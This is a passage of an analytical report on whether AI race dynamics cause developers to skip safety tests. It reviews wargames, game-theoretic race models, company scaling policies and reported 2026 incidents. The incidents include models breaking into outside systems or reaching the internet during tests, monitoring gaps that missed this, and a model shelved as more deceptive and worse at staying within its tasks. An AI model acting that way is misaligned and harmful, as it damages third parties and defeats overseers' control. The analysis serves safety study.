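Delaying a release is unrealistically easy in a role-play exercise, because the player doesn't risk losing customers, staff and eventually the job, as a real chief executive might. Recklessness is also too easy, because the player doesn't have to live with what the AI does to the world. These effects bias the results in opposite directions and may not cancel out.

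Many players also know AI takeover scenarios. Someone who has read *AI 2027* and joins a game based on it will probably suspect the AI from the first round, while OpenBrain's managers had to be persuaded to suspect it. Players from the AI safety community may therefore be more careful than real executives, or less careful if they believe executives are reckless and play them that way. A decision to race in such a game thus partly reflects the players' opinion of how executives think. In the session with the worried Chinese government, the companies mostly behaved as the group expected real companies to behave.

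RAND's evidence is better in this respect because some of its participants had held the kind of post they were playing. But RAND asked participants only for light role-play and let them depart from their assigned positions. A former deputy secretary with two hours, no staff and no President to answer to may give better advice than they did in office.

The facilitator has to invent a lot on the spot, such as whether a test catches a lie or a data centre keeps an intruder out. One player in an AI Futures game wished for a more faithful response to people's creative strategies, but found that the facilitator had time only for quick rulings. The outcome also depends on the player's ability. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be, so humans who catch the AI in a game might not catch a real one.

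The absence of a move from these exercises is also weak evidence that real actors wouldn't make it. When a reader suggested several strategies to the *AI 2027* team, one of the organisers found them plausible but said that none had come up in the wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. Real governments would have longer to think of such strategies than players do in an afternoon.

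The exercises behind *AI 2027* can't independently confirm it, because they were used to write it. The AI Futures Project says it drew on more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people, while the scenario itself mentions about 25 exercises. The current exercise also takes its starting point from the scenario, so if a new group ends up in a close race with China, that is partly because the organisers started them in one.

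Even separate projects share people. Adler and Matt Chessen, a co-author of two of the RAND reports, both reviewed *AI 2027* before publication. This isn't improper in a small field, but it makes agreement between the RAND and *AI 2027* exercises weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

Recruiting players from outside AI safety doesn't solve this problem if they use the same game. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation of the *AI 2027* exercise for the animal welfare movement, which 19 of the movement's leaders played in Warsaw in September 2025. Moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode efforts to protect animals, and governments worried about unrest while there was a risk of war. According to the paper, ordinary campaigning methods such as mass mobilisation struggled. Great-power rivalry was already central to the original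 game, so this isn't independent evidence that rivalry crowds out everything else, though a safety test could easily lose out in the same way.

A more informative exercise would give many groups the same evidence against the same AI and change only the rival. Some would hear that China was two months behind, and others that nobody was close. The organisers would count how many groups suspended the AI. RAND is considering a similar comparison for Robot Insurgency, in which later groups might be able to trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. If groups without a rival suspended the AI much more often, that would support the argument OpenBrain's executives make in October. If most groups in both conditions kept it running because the evidence was inconclusive, the executives would not have needed to cite China to argue for keeping it running.

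## Mathematical models of races

In a mathematical model, unlike in the role-play exercises, a researcher can change only the rival and work out what a rational developer would do. Many takeover stories rely on the claim that a close rival forces a developer to skip safety work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a strong version of this claim, that rational rivals cut their alignment work to the minimum. But it assumes that the rivals care more about being ahead than about being safe, which is close to assuming the conclusion. In other models, developers give up some, all, or none of their safety, depending on a few quantities that rarely appear in the stories.

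### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, but a higher safety level slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the AI. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

| Symbol | Meaning |
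|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
| μ | The highest possible capability. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners |
| s | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |
| Δ | The gap in capability between the best team and the second-best |

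The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The second team can overtake only by being less careful, with a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore overtakes if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't make overtaking worthwhile, which is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

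For example, suppose the two teams' capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 and the enmity is 0.6. The gap is 0.3, so the leader's safety level is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50%. The second team can't do better by overtaking. To win, it would have to lower its safety level to 0.2, which would give it a payoff of 0.2, and letting the leader win gives it the same payoff, 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.7, the second team could win with a safety level of 0.4, and its payoff would be 0.4 instead of the 0.28 it would get by losing.

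If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the chance of a disaster rises to 83%. A close rival makes the leader careless here only if losing is bad enough. With the original gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of a disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
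|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger falls when capability matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and when there are many teams, the best one is rarely weak.

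Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, knows it has to cut corners to win. But when both enmity and μ are low, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's capability than for each team to know only its own.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, a team that is slightly ahead always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up, with two states as the players, but allow for luck. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

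exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m is the race's decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the higher-scoring state's chance of winning approaches 100%, which is the 2013 rule.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead matters more and luck matters less. States that learn about each other's progress may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and abandon safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. The earlier warning about too much information therefore depends partly on the assumption that a tiny lead guarantees victory.

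A government that doesn't know its rival's position can act on a mistaken belief. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In a takeover scenario, people can likewise skip a test because they believe a rival is close, even if it isn't.

### Rivals who have fallen behind

In takeover scenarios, the leader usually cuts corners on safety because a rival is catching up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when the state that is behind would cut corners. In the model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and a disaster would harm both. In each period, either state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build.

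If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state has little chance of winning anyway, the lagging state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous than one with a clear leader. But if the states are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly capable, it uses the technology while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. A story in which a shrinking gap makes everyone reckless therefore assumes moderate hostility or a weak rival, though its author may not have meant to show either.

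Safety research can also increase the total danger. As an invented example, suppose the strongest version of a system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, so both states use a weaker version with a 5% chance. Researchers then cut the 40% to 20%. If that persuades the states to switch to the strongest version, the danger rises from 5% to 20%, even though the research made that version safer. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, this can happen when the states aren't yet using the riskiest technology. Once a technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the danger.

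In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing such a race also chose the unsafe option more often after falling behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. The state of the race explained their choices better than their general attitude to risk did. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, so they need to be replicated. In *AI 2027*, they fit DeepCent, which skips work because it is behind, better than OpenBrain, which is ahead whenever it argues about Agent-4.

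### When a disaster would hurt everyone

A developer that fears a disaster has a reason to slow down, whatever its rivals do. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) look for the point at which that fear outweighs the wish to win. In their model, developers copy whoever is doing best. Careless developers work v times as fast as careful ones, but each careless developer has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

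In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything the developers earn along the way. If everyone is careless, they reach the prize v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. They would do better as a group to be careful if v(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. But a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half, so careful behaviour spreads by imitation only if p > 1 − 1/(3v).

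When carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers all become careless, though all would be better off careful, so regulation helps. Above 78%, developers are careful anyway. Below 33%, even developers who could coordinate would choose speed, and a rule that slowed them down would reduce their average gains. The range in which regulation helps widens as the number of developers grows. In a long race, careful developers do well because they have time to earn money along the way. Han and colleagues find that strict monitoring can then discourage risks worth taking.

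Rivalry makes developers careless only in the middle range, because below it they would hurry even without rivals and above it they are careful despite having them. The percentages themselves don't apply to a takeover, because they are based only on the developers' gains. No sensible government would accept a 30% chance of extinction so that AI companies could work 1.5 times as fast.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, calculates a similar threshold for two countries deciding whether to build a superintelligence. Let W be the value of winning, D the loss from a catastrophe, and q the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If the other country pauses, building alone is worthwhile only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means q must be below W/(W + D). The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

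Above the threshold, neither country gains by breaking a pause it trusts the other to keep. How much a country would hate to lose doesn't affect the threshold, because a country that builds alone can't lose the race. But if one country builds anyway, the other does best to build too, since in this model a second racer doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. A frightened government may therefore race only because it doubts its rival will stop.

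Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, where 1 is the firms' top speed, and the danger begins when the better of the two AIs gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find three cases:

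- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep to a safe pace permanently.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep to a safe pace, and neither firm gains by departing from the pattern alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing breaks down, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing. If the leader expects the rival to slow down too once it has caught up, slowing down earns the leader more than racing. The leader can therefore make either decision against the same rival at the same distance, much as both of the committee's votes in *AI 2027* occur with the same two-month gap.

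Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to keep, because a firm that can hide its best internal models has time to build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that at moderate levels of danger, cooperation fails once the delay between building a model and revealing it gets too long, while at high levels it holds regardless of the delay.

### Removing the rivals from the equations

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when more firms compete, more resources go to speed and fewer to safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." A firm can therefore recognize the danger and still race,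 which a scenario writer could use to make a worried chief executive's decision to continue believable.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes close to applying the removal test to rivalry. In the model, three equal labs compete for a commercial prize and decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Using an assumption from the AI Futures Project, Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 75% when the labs race. The chance falls to 12% if speed no longer helps a lab win the prize, and to 6% if one rule binds all three labs and maximises their joint payoff. Removing the contest therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, compared with 69 under the common rule.

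The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first, and the same is true in takeover stories with two causes. If the labs first take into account all the danger they add but still compete for the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the reduction, or 44% if the starting danger is 25% instead of 75%.

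Gan's figures can't show that real labs race because of their rivals, since Gan assumed how fast the labs race and then chose the value of a head start that would make them race that fast. But the figures do illustrate what one careful lab can achieve. If one of the three labs slows to the common rule's pace, the others cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or even speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

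### Is one test worth skipping?

Most of these models treat safety as a general level of effort. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, both players learn about safety at the same fixed rate, so a player can wait but can't decide to test more thoroughly. Characters in takeover stories usually face the narrower choice of whether to finish a particular test.

A simple break-even rule covers that choice. Skipping the test pays only if

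added chance of losing the race × loss from losing > added chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe.

The left side is the downside of testing, and the right side is the downside of skipping it. In an illustrative case, a company is two months, or nearly nine weeks, ahead of its only rival. All its work stops during the test, while the rival continues at the same speed. The table shows how many percentage points each test adds to the company's chance of losing, under three assumptions about luck.

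| Length of test | No luck: whoever is ahead wins | Some luck: each month of lead multiplies the odds of winning by 10 | Much luck: each month of lead multiplies the odds by 1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 weeks | 0 | 18 | 2.6 |
| 12 weeks | 100 | 84 | 5.2 |

The value 1.08 comes from Gan, for whom winning means commercial leadership and not simply finishing first. The other values are invented.

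If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as losing the race, dividing each number in the table by ten gives the reduction in catastrophe risk at which the test becomes worthwhile. A company whose test cuts the risk by three percentage points should therefore run it for two or six weeks under every assumption about luck. It should run a twelve-week test only if luck matters a lot, because the break-even reduction is then about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 10 and 8.4 under the other assumptions.

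If the executives think losing would be as bad as a catastrophe, they shouldn't divide by ten. The six-week test is then no longer worthwhile assuming some luck, since 18 is more than 3, and the twelve-week test isn't worthwhile under any of the three assumptions. The two-week test is still worthwhile if they believe it would reduce the risk by three points.

An executive and a safety researcher can agree about the rival, the lead and how bad a catastrophe would be, yet disagree about a test because they expect it to reduce the risk by different amounts. In the middle column, the break-even point for two weeks of testing is a reduction of 0.18 points. An executive who thinks the test would cut the risk by only 0.1 points should skip even that short a test, while a safety researcher who expects a reduction of three points should want it to go ahead.

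A developer may also fear that its rival's AI would be more dangerous than its own. Suppose its executives rate losing the race as 10 units of harm and a catastrophe as 100, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if they win and 20% if the rival does. With the extra risk included, they expect losing to be 18 units worse than winning, and the break-even points nearly double. This is a better argument for haste than wanting to win, but it depends on the executives' belief that they are more cautious than the rival, and skipping the test makes that belief harder to defend.

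The lead in this calculation is the time the rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped, which can be longer than the rival gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses an illustrative follower that is six months behind, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading project halted. If the same ratio held for a two-month gap, the rival would need four months, and the company could finish even the twelve-week test and still be ahead. The rival could catch up sooner if it used spies or if the leader published its methods.

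A test that can't detect the danger adds nothing to the right side of the rule, so a lab gains by skipping it if running it would reduce its lead at all. Similarly, in Gan's model, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down if more time brought no new knowledge about safety. A dangerous system would pass such a test anyway, as Halden's Orrery did.

### What a scenario has to specify

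A close rival explains a skipped test only if the story also gives the length of the test and the size of the lead, in the same units. A two-month lead is a poor reason to skip two weeks of tests, but a much better reason to skip twelve weeks. The author should also mention whether all work stops during the test. If the staff can keep working with an older system, as OpenBrain's safety team proposes to do with Agent-3, the test delays the project by less than its full length.

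The value of winning matters just as much. A company that would keep half its customers if it came second has less reason to hurry than a government that expects an enemy who wins to dictate terms. A scenario also has to show how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A two-month lead may decide a race to build an AI that can disable its competitors, but it may matter little in a market where customers switch to next year's model.

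Finally, readers need to know how likely the decision-makers think a catastrophe is, how much they expect the test to reduce that chance, and what they think the rival would do if they paused. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues give the committee a two-month lead but don't say how long the suspension would last or how high any member estimates the risk to be. Either vote could therefore be consistent with a correct calculation.

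In the fictional story of Halden, the research director tells the board that the company's lead is only three weeks. With seventeen days of tests left, Halden could have finished them and still been four days ahead.

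## Recorded decisions to test, delay or release

Halden's board is invented, so a reader can see exactly what it knew when it cut the tests short. Real boards seldom publish their minutes, so outsiders have to rely on company policies, announcements and news reports. These cover a small number of decisions, mostly at two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and none of the decisions involved a takeover. The companies wrote many of the accounts themselves. They have good reason to announce a pause, but a skipped test that did no visible harm may leave no public trace, so the record probably makes developers look more careful than they are. It can show that people under pressure have sometimes decided as the characters in the stories do and sometimes decided otherwise, but it can't show how often.

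### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what protections a model with those abilities needs. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a clause under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

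The clause drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025). But the executives in *AI 2027* couldn't have used it to keep Agent-4 running, because it applies when a competitor releases something dangerous, and DeepCent was only two months behind. The clause's weakness is that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. A group of senior safety staff advises, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

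Anthropic has changed its rules more. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and, as Semafor reported, dropped the pledge. PC Gamer quoted Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, as telling Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

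In the new policy, Anthropic said it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the standards it recommends for the whole industry. A copy from August 2026 still contains commitments that Anthropic will keep only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In Gan's model of three labs, however, one lab's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. The model treats the labs as identical, so if Anthropic really is more careful than its competitors, its absence from the front would do more harm than the model accounts for, but every developer can believe that it is the more careful one.

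Rivals may not fully explain the change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, points out that earlier versions had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The tests were also a problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Even a company with no competitors would find it difficult to keep a promise to stop at a threshold when nobody can tell where the threshold is, so the removal test gives no clear answer here.

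In the takeover stories, people usually waive a check in a meeting about one particular system. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their rules publicly and in advance, without announcing that any particular model needed the exception, which leaves less to waive later. A scenario would be at least as realistic if, instead of a tense vote, the safety team discovered during the crisis that the company had rewritten the relevant rule a year earlier.

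There is less evidence of companies cutting tests short. The Decoder mentions reports from around April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In the terms used for the stories, that explanation is only asserted, because it doesn't identify who made the decision or what they left out. OpenAI was also automating its tests at the time to keep up with more frequent releases, so the shorter reviews could be due to haste, faster tools or both.

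Anthropic published a list of its lapses from the policy's first year. Staff finished one round of tests three days late, which the company says gave them time to improve their methods. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff wouldn't rush. Hardly any takeover stories include such ordinary testing failures, though a dangerous system might pass a test that underestimates its ability.

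### How close is China?

In May 2025 Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. OpenBrain's executives make the same argument in October in the scenario, but Vance is a real official who would be involved in such a decision. The question was hypothetical, and he left the matter open.

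It is unclear whether China is close enough to justify the worry. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has half as much computing power as OpenBrain before the government steps in.

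The two comparisons aren't equivalent, because Epoch AI compared single sites and the scenario gives each company's share of the world total. Computing power alone also doesn't determine how good a country's models are. In the scenario, DeepCent catches up by stealing Agent-2, and a real developer that was behind could also steal or copy models. But if the chip shortage is as severe across China as it is at Horinger, a Chinese developer would struggle to keep up once progress depended on running hundreds of thousands of AI researchers at once. That makes Max Harms's expectation that China will be level or ahead by August 2027 look less likely.

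*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese national push for superintelligence and that American talk of a race could help start one. If that is right, a committee that kept a dangerous system running to beat China would be acting on a mistake. Einstein's regret about the atomic bomb suggests that a committee might still do this, but the remedy would then be better intelligence about the rival, which is easier to obtain than a treaty.

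The competitors that appear most often in recorded decisions are American. At a staff meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). An agreement among American companies might be hard to reach, but the US government could impose one, whereas no higher authority could impose an agreement between the United States and China.

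### A fear of foreign powers that led to more checks

The US government had already shown that it could quickly restrain an American company. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had found vulnerabilities that could allow misuse and were worried about military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere. The order lasted until 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary lifted it after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models.

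An executive order earlier that month had also created a voluntary scheme in which developers offer the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch. Altman said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

In *AI 2027* and the Centre for Future Generations' "Unstable Pause", fear of a foreign power leads officials to loosen checks on AI or speed up its development. In June 2026, the same kind of fear led to an extra check and a delay. Officials then wanted to keep a powerful tool out of foreign hands, which may explain the difference. That goal is a reason to restrict access to the tool, but not to stop using it. The President in *AI 2027* reacts in much the same way to Agent-2. A check designed to stop foreign spies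 wouldn't necessarily detect a model with its own aims.

### Accidents during tests

In the summer of 2026, three companies disclosed security incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions during testing. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. A Meta model reached the internet and hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had made a setup error, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

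Takeover stories are mostly about why a test failed to stop a dangerous system. They rarely cover the possibility that the test itself might give the system a chance to take over, although Sable's overnight mathematics run is similar. Testers have good reason to give a model hard tasks and remove some of its restraints, because they need to know what it can do at its worst. A longer test under weak containment could then be more dangerous than a short one. The break-even rule for skipping a test leaves out this risk, because the only drawback it counts is the time testing takes.

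OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the company's checks failed. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the incident. The protections on OpenAI's public products didn't cover all internal tests, and the company monitored models' reasoning elsewhere but not here. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

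The check existed, but its scope excluded this use, so in a story it would count as narrowed. That gap mattered a great deal to what happened. OpenAI does not cite a competitor as a reason for it. A company might not want to admit to hurrying, just as Hobbhahn expects people to blame a race when it suits them. But a desire to measure the models' full ability and incomplete monitoring are enough to explain the failure without competition.

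OpenAI had warnings before its security team discovered the wider problem on 19 July. One team saw a model using the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how much it mattered, so they had the affected service repaired and the tests restarted. In OpenAI's account, nobody argued for ignoring the evidence, but it didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests. A scenario could include a warning that is lost in the same way, without anyone acting maliciously or voting to ignore it.

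### What the pauses stopped, and for how long

| When (2026) | Company and reason | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
| Summer | Anthropic, after incidents during testing | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI, after a model reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
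| September | OpenAI, after poor alignment results | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with a later model released in November |
| November | Anthropic, without a particular incident | Training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic, until its misuse filters improve | General release of new frontier models | No end date |

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and became stricter in response. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The largest planned run remained on hold. The company began requiring monitoring of all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools, and estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as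 the work it covered. It wrote that the new security work had brought great cost and delay to its research.

Like NeuroMorph after the fictional hospital deaths, OpenAI paused only briefly. By 7 August it had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the "Critical" level, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September and described stronger safeguards for the release. By 11 September, about five weeks after OpenAI first suspected the new level of danger, so many customers were using Astra that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan. Those five weeks may have been enough time to build good safeguards.

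Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or staging some of their work but "neither is stopping". Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks after OpenAI. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes the two as seeming to compete to look the most attentive to safety while trying not to lose customers to each other. Both were reportedly preparing to go public, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to help create a way to slow development. Rivalry can evidently push companies toward caution as well as speed, at least while the public is paying attention.

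OpenAI's September pause was more drastic. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). That safety case addressed the right danger but relied on a false assumption, whereas Agent-5's safety case in *AI 2027* is correct but covers only misuse.

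The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that monitors detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff were expected to pause a run after the most serious alerts if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that class, they missed the limit by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

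The company had made the end of this pause conditional on a confirmed repair and further attempts to break the system. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The change that outlasted the pause was a ban on internet access during frontier model training, which Campbell (2026) reported later that month in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. In Gwern's story, MoogleBook allows this kind of access because nothing very bad has happened yet, whereas OpenAI removed it after two moderately bad incidents.

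A bad test result has also delayed a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and worse at staying within its assigned tasks. OpenAI had close competitors and was losing a product launch. In the takeover scenarios, a chief executive in that situation would propose a compromise. OpenAI instead waited and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

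This is the best real counterexample to the claim that a company with a rival can't act on a worrying test, but it has limits as evidence. Jain had measured failures, whereas the evidence against Agent-4 was circumstantial, and a model that hides its faults better might have passed. OpenAI also already had Astra on the market, so its customers still had a model to use if it waited a month. The fictional Americans were similarly more willing to give up Agent-4 when they had Elara-3.

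### Six weeks of waiting, two or three days gained

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents such voluntary steps alongside proposals for legislation and argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Nine months earlier, Kaplan had told Time that commitments by one company alone made no sense. The delay is compatible with that statement because Anthropic can end it at any time, so it isn't a commitment. In April the company had amended its policy to clarify that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it.

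Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime and other companies can keep working. The estimate doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be if engineers spend the six weeks on its security.

If a six-week delay in training sets a company back so little, the company can hardly use the usual excuse that waiting would ruin its position. During the research explosion in *AI 2027*, by contrast, a six-week halt in September 2027 would give up about six years of progress at the human pace. Because the same pause sacrifices so much more later on, it makes sense for a scenario to put the failure to stop late in the plot, and for real companies to practise stopping early.

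Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who played the AI in one of the role-play exercises, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable" and "verifiable" pacing rather than case-by-case decisions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will publish a policy on the pace of development by that date. Until then, outsiders mostly have to rely on each company's own account of what it has paused.

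### Models that never leave the building

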